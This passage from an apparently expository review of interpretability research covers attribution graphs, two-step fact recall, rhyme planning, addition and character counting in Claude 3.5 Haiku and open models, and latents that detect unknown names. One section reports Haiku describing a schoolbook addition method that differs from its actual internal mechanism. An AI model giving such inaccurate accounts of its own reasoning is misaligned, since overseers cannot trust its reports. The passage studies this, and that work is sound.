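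Interventions can test for such differences because they change the original model, but part of the outcome is nearly automatic. An arrow from latent A to latent B means that B reads the direction that A writes. If researchers suppress A while holding attention fixed, the direct effect on B follows from the same arithmetic that produced the arrow. The informative results are further along, where the change in B should affect latent C and finally the answer. In the Dallas experiment, the weakening of the Texas latents is therefore less informative than the change from Austin to Albany or Sacramento. Lindsey and colleagues also treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence.

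Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They removed latents one at a time and compared the effects on later latents with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs usually identified which effects would be large. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions, but the agreement got much worse over more layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but seemed slightly less faithful in this test, so training a bigger one may not fix the mismatch between the models.

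The interventions in the case studies are also coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents and, after trying several layers, reported the result from the layer with the largest effect. For the Dallas prompt, the results support the claim that Haiku represents something like Texas and uses it to reach the answer, but they give much less support to the graph's individual arrows.

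### Two-step recall without a dictionary

Other researchers had found evidence of two-step recall before the Haiku study, using methods that don't need a transcoder. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether describing Stevie Wonder indirectly made the model recall him internally, and whether strengthening this recall made the model use what it knew about him. For some types of facts, they found evidence of both steps on more than 80% of prompts. On average, the evidence was strong for the first step but moderate for the second. Larger models did better on the first step but not the second.

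Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found that models identify the intermediate person or place in early layers and the final answer in later ones. They suspected that models sometimes fail because the second step starts too late, in layers that no longer contain the necessary knowledge. To test this, they copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, so that the earlier layers could process them. In up to 66% of the cases a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. This explains some of the model's failures but doesn't provide a way to fix them, since the researchers had to try many pairs of layers.

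These studies covered far more facts than the Haiku study, and they make it risky to generalise from the Dallas example. Because of them, the transcoder also deserves little credit for the discovery that models can recall facts in two steps. Its main advantage is that researchers don't have to name the intermediate step in advance. Yang and colleagues had to know that Stevie Wonder was the link before they could look for him, whereas the attribution graph shows both Texas and the shortcut that bypasses it without either being specified. That matters little for state capitals, where the link is obvious, but could matter a lot when researchers don't know what steps to expect.

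Tracing connections between units doesn't require a dictionary either. Arora and colleagues used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to repeat the study of prompts about cities, states and capitals, as they had for the antonym study. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering those neurons. This is probably the best independent check of the Dallas finding, although it concerns a different model. It also weakens the case that a transcoder was necessary.

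### Graphs for open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the original experiments because they can't inspect Haiku's internals. They can, however, apply the method to open models with *circuit-tracer*, a library built by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The library is available on PyPI and lets users compute graphs, view them in a browser and intervene on latents.

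In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reviewed the results so far on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents and attribution graphs. The contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, and several had helped develop the original method. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site by then. When researchers gave Gemma 2 2B the prompt *The state containing Dallas has its capital in*, the model activated latents for Texas and then latents for saying "Austin", and there were also shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. The whole pattern found in Haiku therefore appears in a much smaller model from another company. But the researchers reused the same fact, so the replication is little evidence of how often models take both steps.

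The review also covers cases outside the Haiku study. Hanna and Mueller found latents in a small Llama model that track where clauses end. A sentence beginning "Because the suspect changed the file" could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded", and changing these latents changed how the model continued it. Researchers at Goodfire used a cross-layer transcoder to study how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Many of the transcoder's latents applied only to a narrow range of years, which differs somewhat from what an earlier study by Hanna and colleagues found by other methods. The Goodfire team thinks this narrowness probably comes from how sparse transcoders are trained, so a researcher who saw only the attribution graph could mistake a property of the transcoder for a property of GPT-2.

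The Neuronpedia review gives other reasons for caution. It describes attribution graphs as "execution traces", which show what a model did on one prompt but not its general procedure. The graphs can also break up geometric structure that connects many prompts, as seems to happen with arithmetic. In many cases, the graphs had too many error terms for researchers to trace the important parts of the circuit.

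In the review's comparison of transcoder designs on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer transcoders, though not dramatically. Adding a direct linear connection to the per-layer transcoders lowered their reconstruction error but generally did not improve their replacement scores. Training the whole replacement model to match GPT-2's outputs made its predictions more accurate but also did not improve the replacement scores. Lower reconstruction error or a closer match to GPT-2's outputs therefore doesn't reliably show that a new transcoder will produce better graphs.

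Most of this work used models with at most a few billion parameters, and the mechanisms were often less interesting than those in Haiku. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, even though it had cut back its SAE research. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, so outside researchers can now look for similar mechanisms in considerably more capable models without first training their own dictionaries.

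## Planning ahead in rhyming poems

The best-known finding from the Haiku study concerns poetry. Peng and colleagues cite it as a case where a dictionary revealed an unknown concept.

### "Rabbit" before the second line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could do this by improvising, writing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Or it could plan, choosing a likely last word first and then writing a line that leads up to it. The researchers expected improvisation, with latents for the rhyme and latents for the meaning combining at the last moment to promote "rabbit".

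"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces the word "rabbit" back through an attribution graph and finds important latents on the newline token, before Haiku has written any of the second line. Latents on "it", the last word of the first line, activate latents for rhyming with "it" and similar sounds. The rhyming latents activate latents for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", and these feed into latents for saying "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

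The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" latents on the newline, and Haiku tended to end with "habit" instead, in lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the latents for both words and activated a latent for "green" from another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it on the newline token.

Suppressing "rabbit" also changed words earlier in the line, which pure improvisation would not explain. A second graph, traced back from the word "like", showed that the "rabbit" latents promoted latents for comparisons, and suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison.

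To test this more widely, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly sampled poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, or about 35 of 50 if they tried both words in every poem. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include near misses.

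The 70% measures how often an artificial plan controls the line, not how often Haiku plans. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right latents, or Haiku may not have planned.

### What counts as planning

A future word can be readable from a model's activations without any planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, but the task requires no planning. The paper therefore sets two conditions:

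- **Forward planning:** an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept.

A model writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" might already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". But it would probably write "is" either way, so this would be forward planning only. Haiku's couplet meets both conditions, because suppressing "rabbit" changed the last word and the words leading up to it.

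A stronger form of planning would involve comparing possible endings and choosing the one that allows the better line. Haiku had two candidate endings active at once, but the experiments don't show that it compared the lines they would lead to. The plan also covers only one line, so it is weak evidence about whether models can pursue a goal through a long task.

### Dictionary studies of smaller models

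Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot prompt to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and used SAEs to examine the model. They looked for latents that met two conditions. The latent had to promote a specific later word, and subtracting its direction early on had to change the next token, change at least one token between that and the later word, and remove the later word from the output.

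No latents met these criteria when Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Latents promoting "habit" mattered only at the final step, where latents for sounds seemed to combine with latents for compulsion, as in "had to grab". This is similar to what Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku. The result is a failed replication on one prompt in a much smaller model. The criteria also require a specific word, so they could miss a plan that specifies only a rhyme sound.

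The same model did appear to plan in some of the 60 basic programming tasks that Nainani and colleagues selected. One task was to sort pairs by their second element. While the model was predicting a comma, latents were already promoting the "1" it would later need to select that element. When the researchers suppressed those latents, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. On other tasks the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

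*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses transcoders to study five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One test requires very little planning. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to produce "an" before "accountant". Only the largest model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest always produced "a". In the largest, planning latents for "accountant" activated latents for producing "an". Switching off the planning latents made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many errors, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

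A model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case choosing "an" would not involve planning. The researchers reply that they found similar latents when models chose between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left", where it is much less plausible that the model treats the words as a single unit.

The Qwen3 models did less well at planning couplets. The researchers collected 985 first lines, and the largest model wrote a rhyming second line for about 60% of them. At the end of a first line, the researchers suppressed its rhyme latents and activated the rhyme latents from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

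To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering. They then had the model finish each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to lead up to that rhyme, it should have produced the rhyme more often from that line, but it did so about equally often from both. The graphs suggest that the model usually starts the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, latents for the end of a line of poetry make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

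The larger models had exceptions, such as a latent for saying "night" that became active before the phrase "in the night". Activating such latents in ordinary stories sometimes made the models write a whole phrase to fit the word. This happened more often in larger models, but the latents appeared in a small minority of couplets.

Rhyme latents are also hard to identify. The Neuronpedia review by Lindsey and colleagues reports that, to rhyme with "bent", models seem to combine latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with one specifically for "-ent". The reviewers don't know whether models really work this way or whether transcoders split one feature into several. The automatic search for rhyme latents in Qwen3 missed many of them, so the 40% may understate how well those models plan forward.

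### Steering and patching without a dictionary

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and 85 first lines for each group. To steer a model from one group to another, they added 1.5 times the difference between the groups' mean activations to the activation at a single token at the end of the first line. They then sampled 50 second lines for each of 20 new first lines per group. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

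Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model supply a new last word. If a model had planned the second line around an "-ick" rhyme, it should often complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with the original "trick" or another "-ick" word. Every model did this more often than chance, and they conclude that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters.

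That conclusion seems too strong. An improvising model could also beat chance by writing until a rhyming word happens to fit and ending the line there. Changes in the middle of the line are better evidence of planning. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B from an "-ing" rhyme to an "-ight" rhyme, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The effect of steering also depended on the token. Steering on the last word of the first line worked in every model, but this may just give the model a different word to rhyme with. A model could respond to that change without planning ahead, by looking back at the word only when it produces the rhyme. Steering on the newline, where Haiku's candidates appeared, had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

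Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation on the newline. In all three model families, the largest model had clear information about the rhyme there. They then used activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different prompt. For instance, they took activations from a first line ending in "fear" and inserted them while the model was completing one ending in "fright". These are the shares of second lines that rhymed with the new word when they patched every layer at one token:

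| Model | Last word of first line | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The large Qwen and Llama models therefore encoded the rhyme at the newline but didn't seem to use it from there. Someone who only trained probes could have concluded that they all plan as Haiku does. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the newline. Replacing only what these heads carried changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, compared with 63% when they replaced the whole activation at the best layer. These percentages are rough, since each comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples per pair.

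The two studies largely agree on the observations but disagree about what to call them. Maar and colleagues count a rhyme representation on the last word as part of a plan if it affects the words in between. Ma and Rui say that most models simply keep using the rhyme word, and in their results they use the term "planning site" only for the newline in Gemma 3 27B.

Neither study fully reproduces the "rabbit" result, because planning to end with an "-ight" sound is less specific than planning to end with "night". Maar and colleagues tried to steer the models between "night" and "light" on one prompt, which changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may develop in larger models.

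The researchers found some evidence of a more specific plan outside poetry. When asked how many keys are left after 4 of 7 are lost, Gemma 3 27B normally answers that there "are 3". Steering on the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the change of verb can't explain the change of number. But this was an unusually good example. Across all the test questions, steering produced the new number in at most 9% of cases.

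### Whether the discovery needed a dictionary

A researcher who already suspected that models plan rhymes could have tested the idea without a dictionary, as both of these studies did. The test would also have needed little data, since Maar and colleagues found that a few example lines, or even a single pair, were enough to produce a usable steering direction in the most capable models.

The idea that models might plan was not new either. In 2023, Pal and colleagues decoded upcoming tokens from a language model's activations, and in 2024 Jenner and colleagues found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network. The dictionary contributed evidence against what Lindsey and colleagues expected, and it identified the candidate words and the token where they appeared. The couplet experiments by Maar and colleagues and the Qwen3 experiments both came from the Haiku study. The planning result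 supports the basic-science defense much better than the Dallas prompt does, because anyone could guess the intermediate step in that prompt.

Simpler methods might still have led to the discovery. Patching every token and layer can reveal where a model uses rhyme information without anyone having to guess the location. But someone has to think of changing the rhyme and checking the words before it, and apparently nobody had done that before the Haiku study.

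Maar and colleagues' steering experiments, which used no dictionary, also provide an independent check on what dictionaries show about rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, an SAE latent for words that rhyme with "night" is active on the newline after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, where a rhyme is no longer needed. A similar latent in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't show this pattern. The steering experiments likewise found a strong newline effect in that Gemma model but not in Llama.

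The claim that Haiku represented the word "rabbit" itself in advance has not been tested without the transcoder, because every intervention on Haiku used the transcoder's latents. Anthropic could steer Haiku at the newline using the difference between its mean activations there after first lines that lead to "rabbit" and after first lines that lead to "habit". If that changed both the last word and the words before it, the finding would no longer depend on the transcoder.

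## Addition and counting

Addition allows a direct comparison between a dictionary and other methods on the same question, which poetry did not. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three groups of researchers published explanations of how language models add small numbers, and only one used a dictionary. In the related case of character counting, a dictionary led researchers to a structure that its latents had split into pieces.

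### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's answer to *calc: 36+59=* with an attribution graph, they found two parallel paths rather than the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. One path estimates the sum, with latents for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activating latents for a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, with latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activating latents for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum.

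The latents that match a pair of inputs with a result work like entries in a memorised addition table. Haiku needs some intermediate step of this kind for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold applies, a latent's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, s(a, b) = g(a) + h(b). It follows that

s(1, 4) + s(2, 3) = s(1, 3) + s(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A latent for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive and neither term on the right to be, which is impossible. The same limit applies to neurons, so a model can't get from separate representations of two numbers to their sum in one step.

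Interventions showed that the two paths are largely separate. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 led it to answer 91. Both answers stayed in the nineties, as expected from the graph, but nobody has a good explanation for why the last digits were 8 and 1.

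When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. The graph for that conversation contained the same kinds of latents as the graph for the short prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process. Asking the model is the easiest alternative to using a dictionary, but in this case the model described the wrong mechanism.

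The most surprising result came from the ordinary text that activates the latent for 6 + 9. One example is a table of astronomical observations, in which an observation starts at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted about 39 minutes, so Haiku predicts that it will end at minute 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. Replacing the latent with the one for 9 + 9 changed Haiku's predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This isn't an independent check, but a researcher who studied only arithmetic prompts would probably not have thought to look at citations.

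### Rules in neurons and numbers on dials

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama 3 8B and three other open models without using a dictionary. They used activation patching between arithmetic prompts to measure how much each neuron affected the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to explain most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range.

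Nikankin and colleagues call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics". The following invented rules show how it could produce the answer to 36 + 59, if each rule adds one point to every number it allows:

| Rule | 85 | 94 | 95 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is between 90 and 99 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An even number plus an odd number is odd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The sum is a multiple of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
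| Total | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

No single rule picks out 95, but it gets the most points.

The researchers sorted the important neurons by type of rule, and 91% matched at least one type. They then silenced the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that the rule covers, and generally fell less on other prompts. Accuracy on the covered prompts didn't fall to zero, partly because several other rules also support each answer. The researchers acknowledge that they defined the types themselves, so the 91% doesn't show that these are the model's own categories.

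Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and modelled the activation for a number a as a combination of nine values: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair puts the number on a dial that goes round once every T numbers. A point that goes round a dial while also moving steadily along a line traces a helix, which is what the researchers call the whole structure. A model that stores numbers this way can add them by adding their angles:

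| Dial | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95 or 195 |

The value that grows steadily with the number *a* can distinguish 95 from 195. Earlier researchers had found this method, known as the Clock algorithm, in small networks trained on addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock.

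To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a prompt, then replaced its activation with the helix's nine-value model of the original number. This raised the original answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the full original activation. A baseline with the same number of dimensions, chosen to capture the most variation, raised it by only 6.13. The helix did worse than that baseline on three of five other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't fully describe how models represent numbers.

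In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two numbers to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine how the MLPs combine the two numbers' helices. They suspect the model uses identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

### Do the three explanations conflict?

The helix and the rules mostly describe different levels of the same computation. The helix describes how a model stores numbers, and the rules describe what individual neurons do with them. For example, a neuron for multiples of 5 could read the dial with T = 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons as sums of waves with the same periods as the dials, and these models achieved about 75% of the real neurons' performance.

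Haiku's two paths could also be readings of two dials. If noise shifted every angle by 10°, the reading on the T = 100 dial would be off by almost 3, because each step is 3.6°. Haiku's estimate of 92 is off by about as much. The last digit would still be clear on the T = 10 dial, where each step is 36°.

Researchers disagree about whether the models have a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues think the models rely on many memorised rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark think they rotate a helix, though they allow that this could be one method among several. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so a difference between models can't explain the disagreement. The dispute is about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Haiku's latent for 6 + 9 suggests that a model could memorise the result for each pair of digits instead of calculating a rotation, but the transcoder might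 also have split a rotation into pieces that look like table entries. Silencing the neurons that matter most for 6 + 9 could test this. The damage should be limited to numbers with those endings if the model uses a memorised table, but should spread to other pairs if it uses a rotation.

Five months before the Haiku study, Nikankin and colleagues published the finding that models add with several rough methods in parallel, so the dictionary deserves little credit for it. The Haiku study also used their way of plotting a unit's activity over every pair of numbers. The new findings from the dictionary were the table-like step and its reuse in citations and other text.

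### How Haiku knows when a line is full

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku handles text whose lines have a fixed maximum width. To predict a line break, the model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters so far and check whether the next word fits. The input doesn't state the length of any token. In the main example, the limit was 50 characters, the current line had 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten, including a space and a full stop. Haiku correctly predicted a line break.

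The researchers traced this prediction with an attribution graph built from a crosscoder, a type of dictionary that covers several layers. The graph contained latents for the width of the previous line, the position in the current line and the distance from the limit. Using text they wrapped at many widths, the researchers found ten latents that together cover the character count. Each is active over one range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. The ranges overlap, and they widen as the count rises.

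The overlap suggested that the latents were approximating something continuous. The researchers therefore averaged Haiku's activations for every count from 1 to 150, and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation between the averages. The ten latents reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which could have given the wrong impression that the model stores the count along a straight line.

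A curve lets the model compare two counts by rotating one of them. In a simplified version, the counts lie on a circle and each character takes up 2°, so a line width of 50 is at 100° and a count of 42 is at 84°. An attention head that rotates the count by 16° lines it up with the width. The strength of attention depends on the cosine of the angle between them, which is now 1. With a count of 20, they would be 44° apart after the rotation, and the cosine would be about 0.72. The same rotation lines up a count of 72 with a width of 80, so the head detects that 8 characters remain whatever the width is. If the model stored both numbers along a single straight line, it could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the limit.

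Haiku has several of these heads, each with a different offset. One of them gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but their combined output distinguishes the two cases. In later layers, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Such a boundary predicted line breaks in real text with an AUROC of 0.91.

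The researchers tested the explanation in three ways:

- **Removing the curve:** They deleted the six dimensions from one early layer. This made Haiku's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.
- **Changing the count:** In the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.
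- **Distracting the heads:** Some heads that normally look back to the previous line break also look at the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with a large effect were mostly related to code.

None of these tests needed the crosscoder's latents. The averages came from text with known character counts, and the "@@" test changed only the prompt. The finding has therefore passed an independent check, but the claim about "rabbit" has not yet passed one.

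There is also unusually direct evidence that the dictionary was needed. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain the behaviour using only probes and patching, partly to test whether latents are useful, and made little progress. They hadn't thought to separate line width from character count, didn't expect the width to appear only on line-break tokens, and trained probes that assumed a straight line. This was one team's attempt, and another team might have succeeded. The latents were also hard to use, because dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks and the researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on text with controlled widths.

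Work on open models gives partial support. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* also reports SAE latents that are most active over a limited range of positions, and notes that the latents' automatic labels often miss their role in counting. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B, using tasks such as tracking indentation and the depth of nested brackets. They found curves covered by a series of latents when the model could read the quantity from the token itself. When the model had to combine information from several positions or extract the quantity from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Counting characters also combines information from many positions, so the clean curve in Haiku may not be typical.

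### How dictionaries divide a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked how SAEs represent curves in general. They distinguish three outcomes:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole curve, with no more latents than the curve has dimensions.
- **Shattering:** each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, and few are active together.
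- **Dilution:** many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the curve.

An invented example shows why SAE training can favour splitting a curve. The points lie on a quarter circle of radius 1, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Two latents with those directions can reconstruct every point perfectly, but in the middle of the arc both need a strength of about 0.71. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 times the total strength, the loss there is about 0.14. Nine latents, each pointing to the centre of a 10° stretch, can instead represent the arc using one latent at a time. No point is more than 5° from a latent's direction, and the loss never exceeds about 0.11. Averaged over the arc, the loss is 0.10 with nine latents and 0.13 with two, so training favours the nine even though they hide the simpler description.

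Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on concepts such as temperature, age, colours and days of the week, which form curves and other smooth shapes in the model's activations. These shapes affect what Llama does. For example, moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday gradually changed the probabilities of the two days. None of the SAEs captured the shapes compactly. Adding more latents kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions a shape needed, which they classify as dilution.

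An SAE's dictionary can suggest a division that the model may not make. In Llama, for example, the years form a helix, but most of the SAEs had some latents that activated every ten years, following the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. A researcher who saw only these latents might conclude that the model stores digits and decades separately. Haiku's addition latents could be misleading in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

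Different SAEs agreed poorly on individual latents but much better on the shape that the latents formed together, which suggests looking for groups. Looking at which latents tend to be active together, or tend to exclude each other, worked better than comparing their directions, after allowing for how often each is active. Comparing directions didn't identify the groups because latents for different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Grouping latents by activity recovered the shapes for temperature and colour without labels, and also found a previously unidentified shape for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still consider the method unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

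Crosscoders decomposed Haiku's character count more neatly. Ten latents covered a curve in six dimensions, which is nearly compact, and crosscoders of different sizes divided the curve into similar stretches. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues describe a "complexity tax", because an explanation in terms of many latents and their connections is more complicated than the rotation it describes.

In the counting study, the dictionary helped substantially by showing the researchers which quantities to look for and where, but it also fragmented the structure. They reached their final explanation by averaging activations and studying attention heads. A dictionary can therefore aid discovery even when its latents are not the right units, and the success of the final explanation is not evidence that each latent matches a feature.

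Fragmentation may also explain some of the poor benchmark results. Bhalla and colleagues argue that changing one latent can push an activation off a curve instead of along it, which would make steering unreliable. They also argue that a label for one latent describes only a fragment. A probe on a single latent that covers 35 to 55 characters would be bad at recognising a count of exactly 42. But they didn't rerun the steering or probing benchmarks with groups of latents, so this remains a plausible interpretation. Fragmentation also can't explain the poor results of DeepMind's dense probes on SAE reconstructions, because regrouping latents doesn't restore information lost in the reconstruction.

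## Recognising known names and declining to answer

Google DeepMind's team cut back its SAE research but still credits SAEs with a discovery about how models handle names. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a person, film, city or song. Strengthening these latents can make the model decline easy questions or invent answers. Two of the paper's four authors, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, belong to the DeepMind team, so the team is not a neutral judge of the work.

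### Finding the latents

The researchers took the names of 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete sentences stating facts about each one, such as who directed a film. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. The labels are imperfect because a model can guess a fact correctly, or get the tested facts wrong when it might have got others right.

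They then ran Gemma Scope's SAEs on the activation at the last token of each name and calculated, for every latent,

separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A latent that fires on 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7, the difference between the two rates. For latents that detect unknown names, the score is the unknown rate minus the known rate. To find latents that work for all four types of name, the researchers ranked each latent by its lowest score across the types. A latent that scored 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities would rank below one that scored 0.5 on all four. The researchers also excluded latents that fire on more than 2% of tokens in ordinary text.

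The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top latent for unknown names fires on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

As a check, the researchers tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In the two Gemma models and Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-name latents fired on 53% to 76% of the titles and the known-name latents on 6% to 22%. The latents also don't seem to track how predictable each token is, which was a possible alternative explanation because famous names are easier to predict. On web text, the correlation between a latent's activity and the token's probability was never above 0.07.

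### Steering towards refusals and invented answers

Ferrando and colleagues tested steering on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with 100 questions about unknown names. They added a latent's direction, scaled to about twice the length of the activation, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. With the unknown-name latent, the model declined almost every question, and it also declined a separate question about a well-known basketball player. The known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly, but it did make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown.

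The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the known-name latent did not reduce Llama's refusals at all. The outcome also depended on the steering strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. It declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400, but at 500, still within the range the researchers used, it described him as a professional soccer player.

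In another test, the researchers edited the model's weights so that no part of it could write along the unknown-name direction. Refusals fell sharply, which is better evidence than steering that the model uses the direction.

The latents also affected attention heads that move facts from a name to the end of the prompt. These heads normally attend more to known names. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name latent reduced attention to the name more than random latents did in nine of ten comparisons. In Gemma 2 9B, it did so in only one of ten, but the second-ranked latent did so in nine.

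The SAEs were trained on the base version of Gemma 2, before chat training taught it to decline questions. Because their latents still affected the chat version, the researchers suggest that chat training reused a representation the model already had.

### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

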